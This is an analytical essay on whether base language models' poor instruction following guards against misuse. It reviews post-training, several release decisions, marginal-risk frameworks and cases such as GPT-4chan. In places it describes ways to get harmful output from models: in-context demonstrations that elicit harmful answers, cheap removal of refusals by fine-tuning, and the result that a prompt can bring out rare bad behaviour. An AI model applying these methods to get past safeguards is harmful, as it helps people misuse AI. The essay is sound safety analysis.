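# Does poor instruction following protect base language models from misuse?

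## Base models, aligned models and the assumed safeguard

A base model is a large language model that has only been through pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict how a text continues. It has not been trained to answer requests or to decline harmful ones. Developers usually turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT through a second stage, post-training, but some also publish the base model itself. Base models often don't do what users ask, and some people have concluded from this that such models should be hard to misuse.

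The conclusion matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up the power to restrict access, monitor use and withdraw the model. A developer can still release a closed model later, but can never reverse that release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards of open-weight models. An open base model has no refusal training to remove, so its poor instruction following, if that is a safeguard at all, may be close to the only one it has.

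### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A developer pre-trains a model on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position $t$, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next, $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over enough text, the model learns a great deal of grammar, fact and technique, because these help it predict, but it does not learn a rule that a question should be answered. On the web, the text after a question may be an answer, another question, a complaint that the question has been asked before, or an advertisement.

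*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this gap. According to the paper, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team, working at OpenAI, turned the base model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, that is, trained the finished model further on a small set of examples (about 13,000 prompts). Contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

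The training had a large effect for the amount of computing it took. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. The supervised step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3.

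Post-training has grown since then. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which trains for style and for what people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a program can check.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It can use the same methods as the rest of post-training, with a refusal as the answer to imitate or to rank highest. Developers can also leave it out. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow instructions and left refusals to later versions. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that, in most cases, the models did what the user asked even when this could lead to harm. An aligned model, by contrast, has had both instruction tuning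 and safety training.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model given the request "teach me how to bake bread" might continue it with "in a home oven", as Bergmann suggests in *What is instruction tuning?*, an explainer from IBM. This completes the sentence but doesn't teach the user how to bake bread. After instruction tuning, the model answers the same request with advice on baking bread.

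Recorded outputs look similar to Bergmann's illustrative example. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

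Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, sort such failures into four behaviours. A base model may repeat the question, create further questions, offer additional context, or answer in a form that people do not want. Given the bread request, it might write the request out again, ask which flour is best and how long dough should rise, or explain that the writer has just bought an oven and has never baked before. Or it might give the recipe in one long sentence that breaks off before the end. The list goes back to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), who gave it in nearly the same words some months earlier in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Neither group reported how often each behaviour occurs.

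Some of these behaviours are more reassuring than others. Repeating the question gives the user no new information, but an answer in an awkward form is still an answer, and a person with bad intentions may care little about the form.

Two examples from Ouyang and colleagues show how GPT-3 can fail to follow instructions. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead. When they asked what a list in a short computer program was for, it gave four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. They chose the prompts to show the contrast with InstructGPT, and they noted that GPT-3 answers the programming question about half of the time. The failure is therefore irregular, and one bad output is weak evidence of what the next attempt will produce.

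Base models also differ from one another. According to the RLHF Book's lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, they are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and mid-training, a late part of pre-training on selected text that often includes questions with answers. The bread example probably fits some recent base models less well than it fitted GPT-3.

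Before instruction tuning became common, users could work around these habits with in-context learning. They put a few worked examples, or demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them with no change to its parameters. Wang and colleagues write the prompt as $k$ pairs of questions and answers, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$, followed by a new question $x_{test}$. The model's continuation serves as the new answer. This method fits the training objective because the most likely text after several question-answer pairs and a new question is another answer. Someone who wants the bread recipe can therefore put recipes for soup and pancakes before the request, each under its own question.

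The Manning edition of Lambert's book dates the spread of prompting with examples to around the release of GPT-3 and describes instruction tuning as the practical next step. Examples narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT but did not close it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when GPT-3's prompt had no examples and 71% of the time when it did.

### The assumption in steps

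Wang and colleagues state the assumption in order to reject it. They call it the "prevalent assumption" that the limits of base models in following instructions protect against misuse. The phrase is theirs, and they cite nobody who holds the view, so "prevalent" rests on their word. They do not set out the reasoning behind it either, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1. To misuse a model, a person needs it to do what they ask.
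2. A base model often does not do what people ask.
3. So a base model is a poor tool for misuse, even though nobody has trained it to refuse.

There is evidence for the opening premise. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that making models better at following users' intentions also makes them "easier to misuse", and their measurements support this. When they explicitly told both models to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than those of GPT-3, the base model. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) similarly argues that operating a model well takes skill and experience, and that models that are easier to use could bring in propagandists who lack both.

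Poor instruction following is a weaker safeguard when the harm lies in the text itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists misinformation, spam and phishing among the activities that a text generator could assist, and it links the potential for misuse to the quality of the writing. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, yet it could produce several paragraphs that people found difficult to tell from human writing. A spammer who has one good message and wants fifty more like it needs the model to continue text, which is what pre-training teaches it to do.

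The second premise holds for plain requests, as the frog and the plant varieties show. But the conclusion depends on a further assumption, that a person who gets a useless output cannot easily get a better one. This is reasonable to assume of a casual user who types a question and gives up, but strange to assume of someone who has downloaded the weights. Such a person can reword the prompt, add demonstrations, draw a hundred outputs and keep the best, or train the model further, all without a company monitoring them. Wang and colleagues challenge this assumption with an experiment in which demonstrations drew detailed harmful answers from base models.

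### What a misuser needs from a model

Wang and colleagues write that an attack succeeds only if the model follows instructions accurately and acts on malicious requests despite any safeguards. The model must also have the knowledge the task requires, which is obvious but easy to leave out. A model trained without any recipes, for example, could not teach anyone to bake, however well it followed instructions. Considering knowledge, instruction following and the absence of refusal separately shows where each kind of model falls short.

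| Model | Knowledge of the subject | Instruction following | Absence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, as far as the pre-training data covered it | Unreliable | Mostly yes |
| Aligned model | Yes | Yes | No, as long as the safety training holds |
| Instruction-tuned model without safety training | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |

The entries for knowledge rest largely on Lin and colleagues, who compared base models with their aligned versions token by token. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. The differences were concentrated in stylistic words, safety disclaimers and the vocabulary of refusal, while the facts in an answer came mostly from what the base model already had. A defender of the safeguard can reply that difficult tasks require more than knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to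 post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A base model may therefore lack some problem-solving skill that its aligned version has, and for demanding kinds of misuse this could be a bigger obstacle than its tendency to repeat questions.

"Mostly yes" is the right entry for refusal in base models because they rarely decline, though some released ones do so at times.

On this division, a base model and an aligned model each lack one thing that a misuser wants, so the protection depends on how hard that thing is to supply. With an aligned model, the misuser has to get past the refusals, which according to Wang and colleagues often takes expertise, considerable effort or hardware. A base model has to be made to follow instructions, but that is also the main legitimate reason to download one. Wang and colleagues defend open release on the grounds that companies build applications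 on base models and researchers use them to study alignment. Anyone who instruction-tunes a base model for an innocent purpose and skips the safety training ends up with the kind of model in the bottom row of the table, of which InstructGPT is an example.

### A different claim, about goals

The assumption that poor instruction following protects base models from misuse is easy to confuse with the claim that base models are safer because they have no goals of their own. That claim concerns what a model might do that nobody wants, such as pursuing some end against its developers' intentions. In misuse, the goal comes from a person, so a model with no goals of its own could still serve someone else's. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) warns that people can prompt language models to simulate users with malign intentions.

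*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice scenarios and reported that its measure of "intent" rose with model size in every family, and that chat fine-tuning raised it further in the Llama and Mixtral families. Post-training may therefore make models somewhat more goal-directed by that measure. But a low score for a base model would give no information about what a determined person could get from it.

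Whether poor instruction following protects against misuse depends on whether base models mainly lack the ability to carry out harmful instructions, or lack only the right prompt or a little training. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view, on which post-training draws out and amplifies abilities that the base model already has. If that is right, a base model that answers a request for a recipe with "in a home oven" may be able to give the recipe if prompted differently. If it is wrong, the misuser needs a different model or a great deal of training, and poor instruction following does give some protection.

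## Release decisions and reported misuse

If developers believed that poor instruction following made base models hard to misuse, they would have little reason to withhold them. They might worry more about the assistants they build from them, which do what users ask. Three releases partly test whether developers hold this belief. OpenAI delayed its base model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. Meta published the Llama 2 base models in 2023 with a warning that they needed safety training. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 without the base models behind them. A company can make a decision that fits this belief for other reasons, so the reasons the companies gave matter more here than the decisions themselves.

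### GPT-2, delayed for nine months

GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, but it could continue a text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's account of the release, explains that the company held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media.

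They expected the risk to grow with size because larger models wrote coherent text more reliably. They gave little weight to whether the model followed instructions. A person who wants a fake news story can write the headline and the opening sentence, and a base model will write the rest.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who worked with OpenAI on the study, tested almost exactly this. They gave GPT-2 the first one or two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article and let it continue. They generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes and kept the three or four most readable from each. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. Picking the best outputs by hand makes the model look better than it is, but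 a propagandist could do the same. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the hand-picking with a script that removed texts with obvious faults. They found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The researchers reported that the models learned the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly and could write "substantively consistent text". They had no direct measure of ideology, so they relied on distinctive keywords and on how cleanly the outputs fell into separate topics. Even so, the result suggested early on that someone could adapt a base model to a harmful purpose without teaching it to follow instructions.

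OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into people with little skill, people with moderate programming ability who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. The researchers monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate, and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the researchers attributed much of their interest to press coverage.

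Solaiman and colleagues came closest to saying that poor instruction following protects against misuse when they wrote that it was "still difficult" to get a language model to produce convincing template messages consistently without a lot of human oversight. On this view, a model that is hard to steer is also hard to misuse on a large scale. But they didn't rely on this difficulty to prevent misuse. They expected it to prompt someone to build an easy public interface, and compared this with the DeepFakes app and LOIC, a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic, which both made attacks possible for unskilled people.

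OpenAI decided to release the full GPT-2 model for several reasons, including the lack of observed misuse, the useful applications people had found, and what it had learned from its partners. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because students at Brown University had published a similar one and a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did.

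According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the delay started a debate, but some experts still recommended releasing models in stages. The paper also gives an example of how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Llama 2, published with a warning

Meta took a more open approach in 2023, when it published Llama 2 as both base models and chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta left some sites with a lot of personal information out of the pre-training data, but did no further filtering. Meta wanted the base models to be useful for many tasks, including hate speech detection, which is hard to learn without examples. Its researchers also worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove text about some demographic groups, and they had observed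 that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in later safety training.

Llama 2's pretraining data contained little toxic text. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the documents it checked a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Yet in tests for toxic language, the 13-billion-parameter base model produced it 26.1% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter base model 24.6% of the time. The Llama 1 models closest in size, with 13 and 65 billion parameters, had scored 23.1% and 21.8%. The researchers thought the light filtering of the data might explain why Llama 2 did not beat other models on this test.

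Meta therefore left safety mainly to post-training, and its researchers warned that developers using the Llama 2 base models should deploy them "only after significant safety tuning". This warning seems inconsistent with a belief that base models are safe without further training. But it can only influence people who want to build something safe, because someone who downloads a base model to misuse it has no reason to give it safety training.

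The tests also suggest that deliberate misuse was not Meta's main concern at this stage. The three benchmarks it ran on the base models covered falsehoods, toxic language and social bias. A model can do badly on all three even if nobody intends harm, and none of them measures whether a person could get competent help with a crime. Meta trained its chat models against requests for such help, including ones about terrorism, theft and human trafficking.

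Meta published base models that had never learned to refuse, as a company might if it assumed that poor instruction following protects such models from misuse. But Meta gave different reasons, and other beliefs could have led it to the same decision. It may have thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, or that anyone determined to misuse the models could remove the safeguards from the chat version anyway.

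### gpt-oss, released without its base models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025). They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the smaller one can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had already post-trained both to reason, use tools and refuse unsafe requests. It did not offer the base models in the announcement or explain why it left them out.

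Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a post in a newsletter on open models, noted on release day that the release did not include base models. According to the post, anyone following the field would have expected this, because many recent open releases also lacked them. The post criticized the omission because researchers find small base models the easiest to experiment with. It did not mention misuse as a possible reason for the omission.

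OpenAI may have left out the base models simply because most customers have no use for them. According to Interconnects, OpenAI seemed to be aiming the release at businesses rather than the research community. A less simple explanation is that OpenAI considered its base models dangerous. That would be roughly the opposite of assuming that poor instruction following protects them from misuse. The omission was not a lasting barrier, as a researcher later converted gpt-oss-20b into a base-like model.

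OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to stop them refusing. OpenAI had filtered some dangerous material out of the pre-training data, especially about biological threats. To test what an attacker could achieve, it fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b that did not refuse and that had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field.

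This test separates how a model behaves from what it can do. OpenAI did not count refusals as a lasting protection, because an attacker could train them away. The same reasoning applies to a base model that repeats a question instead of answering it, because an attacker may also be able to fine-tune it to answer.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss-120b would make open models as a group more capable in biology. On most of its tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched even the maliciously fine-tuned version. OpenAI took this as a reason to think the release would add little danger.

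This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, built its advice on open models around the idea in 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

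1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from open models that are already available.

If a scammer wants help writing phishing emails, an open model adds no marginal risk when a closed chatbot would write them just as readily, or when copying old emails from the web would work equally well. It adds very little when a dozen other open models can do the job. NTIA thought open weights might give cyber-attackers the most additional help in the near term with phishing and similar deception.

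The marginal risk of a base model depends heavily on what else is available. If a developer publishes a base model and its chat version on the same day, a misuser can take the chat version, which already follows instructions, and remove its refusals, so the base model adds little risk. NTIA's *Public Safety* cites a 2023 experiment that removed the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. If the developer publishes only the base model, and it contains more knowledge than any other open model, the alternatives are weaker, and the added risk depends on how much work it takes to get useful answers from the base model. GPT-2 was closer to this second case in 2019, when few comparable models were available.

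Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia, lists the framework's six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the additional risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models.

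People who claim that base models are safe because they follow instructions badly tend to skip the first of these steps, since they don't specify who would misuse the model or what that person wants.

NTIA qualified its own approach by cautioning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. It also warned that most research examines models after their release, so evidence of a new danger may arrive too late to keep the weights private. The agency concluded that the evidence in 2024 neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions, and it advised the government to monitor the risks.

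The definition behind NTIA's report comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It covers large models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. A base model that needs only a little extra training to become dangerous would fall within it, even if the model follows instructions poorly. In a comment to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the related argument that a developer's decision not to give an open model dangerous capabilities is "far from final". It gave the example of Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

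### Reported misuse

The best-known case that began with a raw base model is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racist and extremist content. GPT-J is a base model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published a year earlier. The fine-tuned model learned to write in the style of the posts. Kilcher then let bots post its output on the board without telling the other users, most of whom did not realise they were arguing with a program.

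He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which first limited access to it and then disabled it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning his actions. People could download the model before Hugging Face disabled access, and disabling it did not delete any copies they had made.

GPT-J's weakness at following instructions gave no protection here because Kilcher did not need it to follow any. He wanted offensive forum posts, and a model that continues a thread in the style of its training data is well suited to writing them. The case is less informative about harm that depends on expert advice. Making GPT-4chan also took some technical skill, since Kilcher, a researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J rather than just prompting it.

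Someone also reportedly built WormGPT, a chatbot aimed at cybercriminals, on GPT-J. If the report is accurate, WormGPT is an example of what a person can make from a base model. But a chatbot that carries out requests is no longer a raw base model, so WormGPT is little evidence of how useful GPT-J was to criminals as EleutherAI published it.

NTIA mentions a possible case in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employee login details. The agency does not specify whether the attackers used a base model or a chat model, so the case is not evidence for or against the assumption that poor instruction following protects base models from misuse.

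### The easiest tool

Defenders of the assumption can find considerable support in this record. People who want to cause harm usually take the easiest route, which is seldom a raw base model when they can download an open chat model and remove its refusals. Even Wang and colleagues, who set out to refute the assumption, accept that a base model's weak instruction following means it "cannot guarantee helpful responses for malicious users". The forum users whom OpenAI watched in 2019 talked about misusing GPT-2 but apparently did nothing more. NTIA suggested that hackers might not want to spend time and money adapting open models when their existing methods work.

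Cost may also deter some people. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But this barrier protects chat models as much as base models, and poor instruction following is least likely to stop groups that can afford the hardware and specialists.

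The argument that people will choose the easiest tool for misuse explains why they might ignore base models today, but it also depends on an easier tool being available. If developers made refusals in open chat models much harder to remove, a base model without any refusals would become more attractive. The same would be true if the most knowledgeable open model came only as a base model. In either case, the protection would have to come from the difficulty of using the base model itself.

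A more basic problem with arguing from the lack of reported cases is that few people are in a position to report them. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, and NTIA noted that changes to an open model are difficult to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result. Outputs are also hard to trace. Tse and colleagues explain that a company can watermark text that its own service generates, but that users of an open model can run it without a watermark or remove any marking built into the weights. An investigator with a phishing email may therefore be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

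GPT-4chan became famous because its maker announced it. Someone who did the same thing for money or for a government would have had good reason to keep it secret. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues treated public forums as an early sign of what people might be doing in private, and warned that criminal organisations and states could be working on misuse without leaving any visible trace. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

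If many unskilled people had been getting good results from misusing base models, some of them would probably have boasted about it or shared their methods. OpenAI found very little of this with GPT-2, which is modest evidence that early base models were unattractive to casual misusers. It is much weaker evidence about people who can write good prompts or fine-tune a model, because they are also the most able to keep their work secret.

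## Why poor instruction following need not mean inability

The release record does not establish how hard it is for a skilled person to get useful answers from a base model. Research on how language models learn tasks gives some reason to expect it is not very hard, as long as the model learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training. Most of this research concerns harmless tasks or aligned models, so applying it to the misuse of base models requires some justification.

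### One model, many distributions

Given a prompt $x$, a base model assigns a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to every possible continuation $y$, and a user who runs it samples one continuation from this distribution. When people say that a base model cannot answer a request for a bread recipe, they usually mean that few of the likely continuations of that prompt contain a recipe. Recipes may be common among the likely continuations of a different prompt.

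Even with the original prompt, repeated sampling can produce a good answer that the model rarely gives. If 5% of continuations contain a decent recipe, a user who generates 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one, and generating 100 raises the chance to 99%. A 5% success rate is a nuisance for a company that needs every answer to be good. It matters much less to someone who runs the model at home and can recognise a good recipe, although a person who knows nothing about baking might pick a bad one.

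### How demonstrations change the prediction

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation for why a few demonstrations can change a model's output so much. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The paper calls the hidden property that shapes a whole document its concept. In one example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Hardly any real document looks like this, but both statements fit the pattern of a biography, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

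They express the prediction as an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \, d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is the probability of an output if the document has a particular concept. The second is the concept's weight, which depends on how common it was in pre-training and how well it explains the prompt. On this account, a demonstration is evidence about the kind of document, and the model can respond to it without learning anything new.

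The bread recipe shows how the weights can change. Suppose that, after a bare request, a base model gives a probability of 5% to "this text is a question with a full answer" and 95% to other kinds of text, such as a list of questions or a rambling forum post. The user then adds the soup and pancake recipes as demonstrations. Suppose also that each demonstration is ten times likelier in text that answers questions than in the other kinds. Each one then multiplies the odds by ten, so after $n$ demonstrations the odds are

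$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 10^n$$

| Demonstrations | Odds of a question with a full answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 34.5% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 53 | 98.1% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model. If each demonstration were only twice as likely in text that answers questions, three would raise the probability to 30%, and it would take five to pass 50%. More demonstrations can make up for a low starting probability. Starting from one in a million, seven demonstrations that were each ten times as likely in such text would raise it to 91%.

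Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised model. As the number of demonstrations grows, the model's top prediction becomes the best one for the concept behind the prompt, if that concept differs enough from the others. The main difficulty in the proof is that prompts join demonstrations in ways that ordinary text seldom does. In ordinary biographies, for example, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so joins like this count as misleading evidence. The demonstrations must contain enough information about the concept to outweigh that evidence, and longer demonstrations contain more.

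The team also trained small models on an artificial dataset with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. But reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings the first few examples lowered accuracy. A user may therefore need to try several prompts before one works.

### What post-training adds

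Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in their 2023 paper on LIMA, a model they fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. They claimed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). On this view, post-training mostly teaches the model which of the formats it already knows to use with users. Lin and colleagues' finding that base and aligned models usually rank the same token first fits this view. If the hypothesis is right, a base model already has the knowledge and capabilities it needs to answer, and the user only has to supply the format.

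Words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with a measurable quantity. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$ when the program can use a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or some extra parameters, so these methods can all be compared by program length. The hypothesis is that, with a pre-trained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

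In tests on grade-school maths problems, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The program is compressed, so the text it encodes is longer, but that text is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pre-training data. The model's unaided score therefore greatly understated its ability.

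Getting the best performance on a test of instruction following took more, a little over 1.25 megabytes. That is far more than a few demonstrations, which is a fair point in the safeguard's defense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that post-training makes strong performance much easier for a user to reach. The post-trained models hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits, whereas the base models needed megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores. Part of this difference may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both tests.

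The team counted only the length of the finished program and left out the effort of finding it. A misuser might need many attempts to find a short prompt that works, although anyone who finds one can easily share it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning changes. In one experiment they pre-trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. They call such a small addition a wrapper because it leaves the older ability in place. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate and then removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the model's ability to count *a* improved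 again.

They repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method. A comparison model that had seen no twists in pre-training reached 31% after 30 steps and 81% after 3,000. The hidden ability made retraining faster, but the comparison model could still learn a simple skill from scratch. Teaching a model chemistry from scratch would presumably take much longer.

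Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning that hides an ability, whereas instruction tuning brings one out. Their wrapper picture still suggests that instruction tuning may add only a thin layer to a base model. The evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, though, and higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying abilities more deeply.

### Rare behaviours

A low starting probability did little to stop the bread recipe, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something similar for unwanted behaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

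$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. If $\alpha$ is above zero, however small, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$. The length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$ because, as with the recipes, each suitable sentence multiplies the odds of the badly behaved part. A behaviour that is a thousand times rarer therefore needs only a somewhat longer prompt.

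The theorem, sometimes summarised as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability, holds only under certain conditions. The badly behaved part must behave badly after every prompt. It must also keep differing from the well-behaved part by at least a fixed amount, on average, as the text gets longer. If the two parts become more alike, each new sentence does less to separate them. The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it does not cover whether a long answer is coherent.

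Wolf and colleagues focused mainly on aligned models. Their result is a warning about safety training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. They note that the framework also applies to pre-trained models, which are easy to provoke. They tested Llama 2 models on traits such as agreeableness, and a few sentences were typically enough to reverse the chat model's behaviour. They could not separate a real model into its two parts, so they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins.

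For a base model, the rare behaviour is answering a question in full. The theorem gives no reason to think that a low rate of answers under plain prompting will stay low under other prompts. It guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a user can find it, but an obvious one to try is a few questions with answers.

### Where the theory falls short

Xie and colleagues assume that the model reproduces the statistics of its pre-training data exactly, and that a hidden Markov model, a fairly simple random process, generated that data. Real models and web pages are much messier. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes several later Bayesian accounts, including one that avoids the more restrictive assumptions. But *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert judgement for statistical models, cites evidence that language models are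 not Bayesian learners. They violate the martingale property, which roughly requires that a learner's predictions not drift on average as it takes in data drawn from those predictions.

This is a serious problem for the formula as a description of what happens inside a model, but less serious for the argument about misuse, which depends only on the weaker claim that demonstrations make answers more likely.

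More importantly, the theory does not predict how good an answer will be. A probability of 98.1% that the text is a question with a full answer means that the model will probably write something in the form of an answer. But the web contains plenty of confident wrong answers, and a model that continues such text may give another. A wrong answer about bread leads to a bad loaf, but one wrong step in a difficult technical task could make the whole answer useless, and the user might not notice the error.

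A prompt that only sets the format cannot supply knowledge that the model never learned. When Xie and colleagues tested a model on prompts built from concepts absent from its pre-training data, adding examples did not help. A model whose developer removed a dangerous subject from the training data therefore differs from one that knows the subject but answers badly.

Reasoning may also depend on post-training more than style does. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the token choices of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of much smaller models. Earlier work had found that base and instruction-tuned models agree more as an answer gets longer. The reasoning model's disagreement with a small base model instead fell to about 20% of tokens and then rose to around 30%. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning is less superficial than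 instruction following.

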